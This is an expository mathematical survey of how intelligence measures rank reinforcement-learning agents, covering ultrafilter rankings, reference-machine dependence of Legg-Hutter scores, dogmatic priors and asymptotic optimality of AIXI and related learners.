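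The alternative is a "free" ultrafilter, which has no dictator. Free ultrafilters exist, but every proof of this is non-constructive. Nobody can specify one explicitly, so nobody can use one to compare actual agents with mixed results. If A wins in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters rank A first and others rank B first. No single environment is a winning bloc, so by the third and fourth properties, every set that omits only finitely many environments is a winning bloc. An agent could fail in the first billion environments without any effect on its rank, so tests would not help either.

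Alexander accepts that his method is useless for concrete calculations, but values it for proving theorems about how changing an agent changes its rank. For example, suppose the team $A \oplus B$ acts as A if the first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B above B′, then $A \oplus B$ ranks above $A' \oplus B'$. This is because either the environments with an even first observation form a winning bloc, or those with an odd one do. If the even ones do, the two teams act like A and A′ throughout that bloc, so they rank in the same order as A and A′. The same argument applies to B and B′ in the odd case.

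Scores that count the size of a lead can violate this. Suppose that even and odd environments have equal weight, and that the agents have these average values:

| Agent | Even environments | Odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| $A \oplus B$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| $A' \oplus B'$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

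The team of better agents is worse because it uses each agent where that agent is weak. Alexander left open whether his theorem holds for $\Upsilon$.

Alexander also proves that every team of this kind ranks exactly level with one of its members, which is harder to accept. An agent that recognizes whether it is playing chess or Go and hands over to the right specialist therefore could not outrank both specialists, however useful the combination is. He suggests that his comparisons may be too "monolithic" to capture real intelligence.

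A third group of theorems concerns agents that stop trying to earn rewards. Suppose that no single reward exceeds 1 and that an agent can skip a turn for a reward of 0. If A ranks above B, and B would rank the same if it stopped after reaching a total of $r$, then A can stop at $r + 1$ and still rank above B. This is because B's total stays below $r + 1$ in almost all environments, where the ultrafilter defines "almost all". If rewards are never negative, an agent also never ranks below a version of itself that stops early. With negative rewards it may, since continuing can lose rewards it has already earned. Alexander concludes that the ranking should then depend on how much risk we are willing to accept. He leaves this choice to the ultrafilter, along with preferences about early and late rewards, so the definition is shorter but still depends on these choices.

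### Agents built for different protocols

All of these rankings require that the agents can act in the same environments. This fails if one laboratory builds agents that wait for a first percept and another has environments in which the agent moves first. Alexander and Pedersen consider the obvious conversion, which gives the agent an artificial first percept with reward 0 and a default observation. This conversion can erase real differences between agents. For example, a capable agent $\pi$ can have a sabotaged version that behaves like $\pi$ if the first percept is the default one and like the dual agent $\bar\pi$ otherwise. $\pi$ ought to rank higher than the sabotaged version, but after conversion both always receive the default percept, so they are the same agent. If a ranking for the percept-first protocol places $\pi$ above the sabotaged version, then no ranking for the agent-first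 protocol can order all converted agents as they were ordered before conversion.

In a later version of *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen give a general definition of a translation between protocols. It converts each agent $\pi$ of the first protocol into an agent $\pi^*$ of the second, and each environment $\mu$ of the second into an environment $\mu_*$ of the first. For any two agents, it must satisfy

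$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu < V^{\rho^*}_\mu \quad\text{if and only if}\quad V^\pi_{\mu_*} < V^\rho_{\mu_*},$$

and it must not make all agents or all environments equivalent. For every ranking by ultrafilter in the second protocol, there is then one in the first that agrees with it about all translated agents. They were unable to prove anything comparable for Legg-Hutter intelligence.

The definition applies to four protocols with whole-number rewards, in which agents and environments may each be deterministic or random. A translation turns agents of the first protocol into agents of the second, and environments of the second into environments of the first. It is therefore easy if the second protocol allows at least the same agents and no additional environments. For example, a deterministic agent already counts as a random agent that gives one action probability 1. Five of the twelve possible translations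 are easy in this way.

Alexander and Pedersen argue that the other seven translations are impossible, and therefore that no two of the four protocols are equivalent. The argument is sound for the four translations from random to deterministic agents. Mixing an agent that earns 0 with one that earns 1 produces agents with expected rewards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the environments are deterministic too, the translated agents can earn only whole numbers, and infinitely many different whole numbers cannot fit between two others. The cases with random environments reduce to this one.

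The proof has a gap in the other three cases, which go from deterministic to random environments. It compares one agent's rewards in two environments, whereas the definition only requires preserving the order of two agents in one environment. When the agents are deterministic, a crude translation satisfies the definition. It divides the agents into two groups by their first action and translates every agent in a group into the same representative. For each random environment, the corresponding deterministic one gives a reward of 1 to the group whose representative does better in the random one and 0 to the other group, or 0 to both if the representatives tie. This preserves every comparison between translated agents but discards everything about an agent except its first action. A useful definition would have to exclude such translations, for instance by requiring that agents with different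 abilities remain distinguishable.

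## How the ranking depends on the reference machine

An environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, depends on the length of its shortest program, and that program may be short on one universal machine and longer on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Suppose $U$ and $U'$ are both universal. Then some program $q$ makes $U'$ imitate $U$, much as an interpreter lets a computer run programs written in another language. If $p$ is the shortest program for $\mu$ on $U$, then $q$ followed by $p$ is a program for $\mu$ on $U'$, so $K_{U'}(\mu) \leq K_U(\mu) + \ell(q)$. The same argument works in the other direction. If $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters,

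$$|K_U(\mu) - K_{U'}(\mu)| \leq c \quad \text{for every } \mu.$$

Switching machines therefore multiplies every weight by a factor between $2^{-c}$ and $2^c$. Legg and Hutter describe $K$ as nearly independent of the machine, because $c$ is the same for all environments and should be small for reasonable machines. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), expected complexities on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small enough that one can still speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. But a weight depends exponentially on complexity, so a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about $10^{30}$. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) also points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

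### One bit can reverse a ranking

In the earlier example with three environments, B led A by 0.266 to 0.253 when the complexities were 2, 3 and 5 bits. Suppose that another machine has a 1-bit program for the first environment and agrees about the other two. The first weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the sums become

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.9}{2} + \frac{0.2}{8} + \frac{0.1}{32} \approx 0.478, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.5}{2} + \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.9}{32} \approx 0.391.$$

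A now leads clearly, although both agents behave as before. The order can change because switching reference machines multiplies each environment's contribution by a different number. Multiplying both agents' sums by the same number would preserve the order.

We can calculate how large a lead has to be to survive any such switch. Let $P$ be the sum of the leader's weighted leads in the environments where it does better, and $N$ the sum of the other agent's weighted leads elsewhere. In the worst case, the switch divides $P$ by $2^c$ and multiplies $N$ by $2^c$, so the order is certain to survive if

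$$\frac{P}{N} > 4^c.$$

B's weighted leads over A total 0.1125 and A's leads over B total 0.1, so the ratio is 1.125. The ratio would have to exceed 4 even if the constant were only one bit, and $10^{60}$ if it were 100 bits.

### Predicting and acting

The constant is much less of a problem for prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable binary sequence is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity. A different machine therefore adds only a constant to the bound. This hardly matters over a million predictions, but it can matter a great deal over 50, because a bound of 200 errors is useless when at most 50 are possible.

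The Two Coins Game shows how data outweigh the prior. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, each toss of the pair provides on average 0.56 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the coins are fair, whatever the player guesses. A reference machine that makes the program for the biased game 20 bits longer therefore delays the learner by about 36 tosses, and one that makes it 100 bits longer delays it by about 180. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar result for predictors trained on data from a universal prior. The average-case guarantee for these predictors has the same form when the test data come from another machine's prior, for sequences of any length, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

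An agent whose actions affect what it observes may never receive the evidence that would correct its prior. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle while it stays outside a door, and it considers two possible environments. In the first, going through the door earns 1 in every later cycle, and in the second it earns 0. If their complexities are 4 and 5 bits, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the first, so the agent goes in for an expected reward of 2/3 per cycle. On a reference machine that reverses the complexities, the expected reward is only 1/3, so the agent stays outside. Both environments produce the same percepts outside the door, so after a million cycles the odds are still 2 to 1 against the first.

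Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly but generally not those of actions it doesn't take. They conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. The reference machine therefore affects comparisons between agents through both the weights in the score and the behaviour of any agent that uses a universal prior.

### Hibbard's one-bit environment

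Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that some restriction on the machine is necessary. A shorter version appeared as *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). Choose any environment $\mu$ and any universal machine $U_0$, and build a new machine as follows:

- The program "1" runs $\mu$.
- A program that starts with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1 never halts.
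- A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros runs the rest of its bits on $U_0$.

The new machine is universal because it can run everything $U_0$ can. But $\mu$ now has complexity 1 and weight 1/2, while every other environment needs at least $n+1$ additional bits. With $n = 19$, the other environments have a total weight of less than a millionth. Every agent's score is then half its value in $\mu$, plus less than a millionth.

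When $\mu$ is the first of the three environments, A scores about 0.45 and B about 0.25. When $\mu$ is the second, A scores about 0.10 and B about 0.45. If $\mu$ is chess, Deep Blue outranks every agent that plays noticeably worse chess, however versatile. Hibbard applies the same method to AIXI. A finite table of AIXI's possible actions is enough to build an environment that gives AIXI no reward for the first $n$ cycles and some other agent full reward. On a reference machine that makes this the one-bit environment, the other agent can score higher.

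The construction can reverse any ranking of two deterministic agents that behave differently, because each has a buddy environment in which it does better than the other. Making the lower-ranked agent's buddy environment the one-bit environment puts that agent first.

### What happens with equal weights

Hibbard also considers weighting environments equally. This requires a finite class, so he replaces Turing machines with finite state machines. Such a machine has $n$ states, and for each state and action a table gives the next state, the observation and the reward. He divides the weight for each $n$ equally among all machines with $n$ states, and sets a lower and an upper limit on $n$. The lower limit prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score, and the upper limit keeps the number of environments finite.

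He then proves a "no free lunch" theorem, named after results by David Wolpert and William Macready about optimization algorithms. The theorem assumes that an environment can never return to an earlier state and runs for at least as many cycles as the score counts. Under these assumptions, all agents have the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

The proof rests on changing one reward at a time. Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$, and group the environments by the reward $r$ they give for taking $a$ in $s$. Changing only this entry turns an environment in one group into an environment in another, so the groups match up one to one. Two matched environments behave identically until the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Since $s$ never recurs, the probability $P(s,a \mid i,f)$ that this happens in cycle $i$ is the same in both. Each reward therefore accounts for an equal share of the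 total probability. If $F$ is the set of environments with $n$ states and $R$ the set of rewards, then

$$\sum_{f \in F} \mathbf{E}(r_{f,i}) = \sum_{r \in R} r \sum_{s,a} \; \sum_{f \text{ giving } r \text{ for } (s,a)} P(s,a \mid i,f) = \sum_{r \in R} r\, \frac{|F|}{|R|}.$$

The last step holds because in cycle $i$ the agent takes exactly one action in exactly one state, so the probabilities over all rewards, states, actions and environments add up to $|F|$. Dividing by $|F|$ leaves the average of the possible rewards for every cycle, whatever the agent does.

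A small example shows how much depends on the ban on repeated states. If an environment passes from state 1 to state 2 and then stops, with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, there are four rewards to fill in and so 16 possible environments. Averaged over these, an agent that always goes left collects a total reward of 1 over the two cycles. An agent that goes left first, then repeats the action if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't, also averages 1, because the rewards in state 2 don't depend on the reward in state 1. If the environment instead stays in one state for both cycles, there are only two rewards to fill in and four possible environments. Always going left still averages 1, but the agent that switches after a 0 averages 1.25.

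Hibbard defends the ban by citing the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the physical universe never returns exactly to an earlier state. People still predict the future, because new situations resemble old ones. He infers that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps predict their future. He proposes using short programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that similar actions tend to have similar effects. This rules out his own one-bit construction, but someone still has to choose the language.

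### The indifference prior

Hibbard asked whether some universal machine would give all agents nearly the same Legg-Hutter score. He saw how to build one if the score summed over all programs instead of counting each environment once. Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" does this in a different way. They consider an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles and two actions, 0 and 1, and define a new machine $U'$ by

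$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s_{1:t}).$$

The first $m$ bits of every program act as a mask. If bit $i$ is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action in cycle $i$ for the other possible action before passing it to the environment. It passes on all other actions unchanged, including every action after cycle $m$. All masks have the same length, so programs with exactly half the total weight swap the action in each of the first $m$ cycles, and the percepts of those cycles have the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

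Suppose that action 1 earns a reward and action 0 does not. Under the mixture from $U'$, both actions have a 50% chance of reward in the first cycle. The agent learns the first bit of the mask from the result, but the second bit is independent of the first, so the chances are equal again in the next cycle. Every policy is optimal for this AIXI, and its actions depend only on how it breaks ties. With an infinite lifetime and discounting, a large enough $m$ makes all scores agree to within any desired margin.

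Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. For a given machine, the effect also disappears once the lifetime is far enough above $m$.

### The dogmatic prior

Their "dogmatic prior" does not depend on a finite lifetime. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first deviation, it gives reward 0 forever. The new prior is the mixture

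$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some positive weight through $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so the probability it assigns to $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating yields no reward in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so the value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If following $\pi$ has a value above $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$.

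For example, let $\pi$ always guess 0 in the Two Coins Game and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. AIXI is then 99% certain that any other guess will end all reward, so it expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from deviating. Guessing 0 earns far more, since it wins a quarter of the time with fair coins. AIXI guesses 0 as long as the expected reward of $\pi$ stays above 0.01, although guessing 1 would win twice as often. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence. With the matching prior, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than a random guesser.

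If an agent cares only about the next reward and its actions cannot affect later percepts, as in sequence prediction, the threat has no effect and AIXI does succeed. For more patient agents, the result also applies to other Bayesian learners, provided we can freely reweight their environments.

### How far the scores can move

On any fixed machine, computable policies can get as close as desired to either the lowest possible score or AIXI's score by storing a finite table of actions. Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores close to the minimum and build a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI imitate it. The resulting AIXI scores almost as badly as possible on the original machine.

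Changing the reference machine used for scoring can give AIXI a score near 0, even if AIXI itself stays the same. Suppose the new machine assigns weight $1-\varepsilon$ to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, while a policy that starts with a different action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, every policy with a deterministic first action scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999, so the score depends almost entirely on that action.

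Conversely, for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. That maximum may be low, because the dogmatic prior favours a policy by punishing the alternatives, not by raising the policy's own reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory. "Relative" is the better description, because once the machine, the class of environments and the scoring are fixed, the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though the theory doesn't determine which machine to fix.

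### Restricting the machine by size

Legg and Hutter discuss limiting the complexity of the reference machine. One way to do this, which Hibbard mentions in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is to choose the universal machine with the fewest states. This would exclude machines with a long table of special cases. But the number of states depends on conventions such as how many symbols and tapes the machine has, so we would have to choose those conventions first.

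Another proposal is to start from a familiar machine $U$ and admit only machines with short interpreters to and from $U$. Leike and Hutter calculate how long these are for their two constructions:

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

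The entries are upper bounds. For a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, the indifference prior needs up to 1,000 bits in one direction, so a limit of a few hundred bits might exclude it. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only 7 bits in that direction, and a $\pi$ as simple as "always guess 0" adds little in the other. A limit large enough to allow ordinary differences between programming languages would probably admit this prior. Leike and Hutter also object that the proposal only moves the choice to $U$.

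### Looking for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to avoid choosing a machine by hand. His idea is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He gives the example of a random string of a million bits, which has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints this string when its program is "0" and otherwise drops a leading "1" and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. On the second machine, the string has a probability above 1/2. The second machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the second.

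He turns this into a random walk over machines. Once a universal machine has read a random bit, the way it handles the remaining input defines a machine. The walk moves to that machine, skipping any that are not universal. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over machines, which would remove the arbitrary choice of reference machine.

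Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ random bits and then becomes $M_{i+1}$, unless all the bits are 0, in which case it returns to an ordinary machine. The probability of never returning is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(1 - \tfrac14\right)\left(1 - \tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289,$$

so the walk can drift away forever. Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but the choice of set is then arbitrary.

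A second proof gives a more general reason. Any computable relabelling of the output strings turns one universal machine into another and leaves the pattern of imitation unchanged. Natural weights would therefore have to give equal probability to infinitely many strings, which is impossible unless that probability is zero. Müller believes every attempt to remove the dependence will fail for this reason, but he proves it only for his own approach. The difficulty clearly affects the ranking of agents, because Legg and Hutter define an environment's complexity by its position in a list, and reordering the list is a relabelling.

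Averaging over all universal machines with hand-chosen weights leaves as much freedom as choosing a single machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that both approaches produce the same class of priors.

### Stating the prior, or defending it

If no machine is privileged, one can state the prior as a modelling assumption. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", the choice each person would expect the others to make. Everyone then states their additional knowledge and preferred programming language separately, and the theorems account for their effect. This makes the assumptions visible, but two people with different additions may still rank two agents differently.

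A stricter approach accepts only results that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this rule for the predictions of a physical theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding, and proves its main theorem about that prior for every such choice. The rule is too strict for ranking agents, because Hibbard's construction can reverse the order of any two agents that behave differently.

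Others defend the preference for simplicity itself. Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is not arbitrary, since it has a mathematical motivation in algorithmic information theory. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines the assumption of equal weights in classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels of some objects and must guess the rest. If all labellings are equally likely, the known labels carry no information about the others, and every algorithm is wrong half the time when there are two labels. Under the same assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow.

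Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under Solomonoff's prior, some algorithm errs less than half the time when the set of objects is large and only a fixed number of labels are missing. The labelling that gives every object a 1 has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed positive number however many objects there are. An algorithm that predicts 1 after seeing only 1s therefore has an advantage. They call this result "extremely weak", and they leave out problems in which actions affect later observations, which they consider more complicated.

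Their argument is a good reason to reject equal weights, but it is not enough to choose a machine. Both machines in the three-environment example favour short programs, yet a different agent ranks first under each. The dogmatic prior also comes from a universal machine. Hibbard adds that Occam's razor applies to answers, but the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer programs may be harder questions that deserve more weight. However, the total weight has to be finite, so very complex environments must eventually receive little of it.

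### Checking a claimed ranking

Someone who claims that one agent outranks another should therefore specify the reference machine, including how it encodes environments, actions and rewards, then vary the machine and recalculate the scores. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), small modifications to a simple reference machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic machine. Their test doesn't show how the agents would rank on a machine of a different design.

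For the three environments, we can change one complexity at a time by one bit:

| Complexities in bits | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 (original) | 0.253 | 0.266 | B |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.478 | 0.391 | A |
| 3, 3, 5 | 0.141 | 0.203 | B |
| 2, 2, 5 | 0.278 | 0.378 | B |
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.241 | 0.209 | A |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.256 | 0.294 | B |
| 2, 3, 6 | 0.252 | 0.252 | tie |

B's lead disappears in three of the six variations, so the order of A and B should count as unresolved.

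A third agent, C, has values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. B does better than C in all three environments, so no change of weights can reverse their order. A does worse than C in the second environment, but A's weighted lead in the first is 0.175, which is 14 times C's weighted lead of 0.0125 in the second. Changing each complexity by at most one bit can reduce this ratio by a factor of at most $4$, so A stays ahead. If the first environment becomes two bits longer and the second two bits shorter, the ratio falls by a factor of $4^2 = 16$ and C moves ahead. The result to report is that B outranks C on every machine, that A outranks C if machines differ by no more than one bit, and that A and B have no stable order. These statements hold only for the three environments tested, since in the full class some environment favours C over each of the others.

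## Comparing a learner with the best possible policy in the long run

A learner can also be judged without weighting the environments, by checking whether it eventually does as well in each environment of the class as the best policy for that environment. It must succeed in all of them to pass, so weights would make no difference.

Suppose that a learner $\pi$ has reached the history $h_{<t}$ in environment $\mu$. Its gap in cycle $t$ is

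$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}).$$

Both terms are discounted values from cycle $t$ on, divided by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$. Without this division, both would shrink to zero with $\Gamma_t$, so every learner would pass. Both values start from the learner's own history, so the best policy has to continue from whatever situation the learner has reached.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak version of this test. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a third version, based on expectations. In every environment of the class, the gap must satisfy one of these conditions:

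- Strong asymptotic optimality: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: $\mathbf{E}(\Delta_t) \to 0$.

The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose that one button always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.95$. An agent that presses the bad button in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a gap of at least 0.05 each time, because the next reward has weight $1-\gamma$. It therefore fails the strong test and the test in mean. But it presses the bad button only ten times in the first 1,000 cycles, and the share of bad presses shrinks toward zero, so it passes the weak test.

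A second agent divides time into blocks, the $n$-th of which runs from cycle $2^n$ to cycle $2^{n+1}-1$. At the start of each block, it decides with probability $1/n$ to press the bad button throughout. Its expected gap shrinks roughly like $1/n$, so it passes the test in mean. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability one the agent presses the bad button throughout infinitely many blocks. Each block contains about half of all cycles up to its end, so the average gap keeps returning to about 1/2 and the agent fails the weak test.

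### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof with two actions. Staying put earns a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Leaving starts a detour that earns no reward and returns the agent to where it began. A detour that starts in cycle $t$ lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a detour lasts 90 cycles if it starts in cycle 100 and 135 if it starts in cycle 1,000.

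Suppose that AIXI kept taking detours forever. Leaving in cycle $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$, and AIXI's predictions about the rewards of its own behaviour become correct, so the value it expects at the start of a detour would approach 0 over successive detours. But the detour environment $\mu$ has a positive prior weight $w(\mu)$, and its weight never falls below this because $\mu$ is deterministic and fits everything AIXI has observed. Staying put forever earns 1/2 in $\mu$, so it always has an expected value of at least $w(\mu)/2$, whatever happens in the other environments. If $w(\mu)$ is 1/1000, for example, AIXI can always expect at least 0.0005 from staying put, while any detour after cycle 2,000 is actually worth less. AIXI must therefore take its last detour before some cycle $t_0$.

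A second environment is identical until $t_0$, but from then on leaving gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it stays and receives 1/2 forever. Its gap is 1/2 in every cycle from $t_0$ on, and it fails all three versions of the test. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The proof applies to every learner that maximizes expected reward under a fixed mixture of all computable environments. Changing the reference machine does not avoid this failure, because any machine gives $\mu$ positive weight.

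The problem is a lack of data, since AIXI can succeed if its history contains enough exploration. Hutter proved that if some sequence of policies approaches the optimal value in every environment of a class along a given history, then the Bayesian learner also approaches it in the true environment along that history. It follows that the learner approaches the optimal value in finite Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to every state, provided the horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a roughly fixed number of cycles, which becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon. With a fixed horizon, however, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from exploring even these environments.

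### What deterministic policies cannot achieve

Lattimore and Hutter ask whether any other learner could be asymptotically optimal. They consider deterministic computable environments and deterministic policies, which map each history to an action. Their first theorem shows that no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount function.

The proof starts with an environment where going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives none. With $\gamma = 0.95$, going down six times in a row reduces the value at the start of the run from 0.5 to at most $0.5 \times 0.95^6 \approx 0.37$. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some cycle $T$ it never does it again. The proof then changes the environment after cycle $T$ so that the sixth down in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every later down. The policy never receives this reward, so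 its value stays at or below 0.5. Going down forever has a value of $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so the policy's gap is always at least 0.27.

A weakly optimal policy may explore forever, as long as it does so in a vanishing share of cycles. Whether this is possible depends on the discount. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under the quadratic discount, which Hutter recommends. Under this discount the horizon equals the agent's age, so an agent in cycle $t$ would have to explore from cycle $t$ to cycle $2t$, which is not a vanishing share.

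Suppose the action up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Every such stretch of going down lowers the average value over the first $2t$ cycles by more than 1/64, so a weakly optimal policy can go through only finitely many of them. In an environment where such a stretch unlocks a reward of 1, the policy eventually falls short of the best possible policy by at least 1/8 in every cycle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the general result, which Lattimore proved in 2013, that a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

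Geometric discounting meets this condition, and for it Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. The policy goes through a fixed list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle $i$ it also has a probability of $1/i$ of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log i$ cycles. Four facts make this work:

- Each environment that the history refutes is gone for good, and the policy never moves past the true one, so it eventually settles on a single environment.
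- The probabilities $1/i$ have an infinite sum, so the bursts never stop.
- The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, and each has the same small positive chance of following the true environment's best policy for a whole horizon. If that would expose an error in the chosen environment, some burst eventually does so.
- Bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million cycles, and their share approaches zero.

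Lattimore and Hutter can turn this into a deterministic policy by replacing the random choices with a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness, though doing so takes some technical effort.

The existence result requires the discount. Lattimore and Hutter remark that it no longer holds if Legg and Hutter's limit on the total reward replaces the discount, although all the impossibility results still do.

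### No computable learner passes

The policy above is not computable, because no algorithm can find the first environment that fits the history in a list of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter show that this is unavoidable. For any computable policy $\pi$, consider the environment

$$\mu(h_{<t}\,a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \neq \pi(h_{<t}),\\ 0 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}).\end{cases}$$

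The environment's program runs $\pi$ on the history and rewards the agent only for choosing a different action. The environment is computable because $\pi$ is. The optimal value is always 1 and the value of $\pi$ is always 0. This is called a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number, because it builds an object that differs from $\pi$ at every step.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple modification of the argument excludes strong optimality for such programs. The environment can estimate how likely each action is and give a reward of 1 only for the action that seems least likely. With two actions, the agent then earns reward with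 probability little more than 1/2, so its gap is never much below 1/2. A gap this large in every cycle also rules out weak optimality and optimality in mean.

How serious this problem is depends on how likely such an environment is to occur. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the diagonal environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats and would normally appear only if something were working against the agent. They concede that another learning agent might work against it, which could lead to an arms race of increasingly complex policies.

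Smaller classes also avoid the problem. If a program can list all the environments in the class, as it can for deterministic finite Markov decision processes with rational rewards, a computer with a source of random numbers can run their weakly optimal policy. The full class requires going only modestly beyond computability. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct learners that are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it is right. These learners approach optimal play even against others of the same kind.

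### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Two learners extend these results to environments with chance. Both start from a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does, and add exploration. In his 2013 thesis, Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but when it could expect to learn enough within its horizon, it spends a whole horizon on learning as much as possible. It measures what it learns by the information gain, the distance between its beliefs after and before an observation:

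$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid \text{new history}) \log \frac{w(\nu \mid \text{new history})}{w(\nu \mid \text{old history})}.$$

The earlier example of the door illustrates the difference from AIXI. If the odds are 2 to 1 against a reward behind the door, AIXI stays outside forever. Going through would settle the question, for an expected information gain of

$$\tfrac13 \log_2 3 + \tfrac23 \log_2 \tfrac32 \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

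BayesExp goes through once its threshold for exploring, which shrinks over time, is below this amount.

Thompson sampling doesn't measure information at all. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown rewards. The version that Leike and colleagues analyse repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to its current weight $w(\rho \mid h_{<t})$.
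2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, long enough to cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight, where $\varepsilon_t$ decreases to 0.

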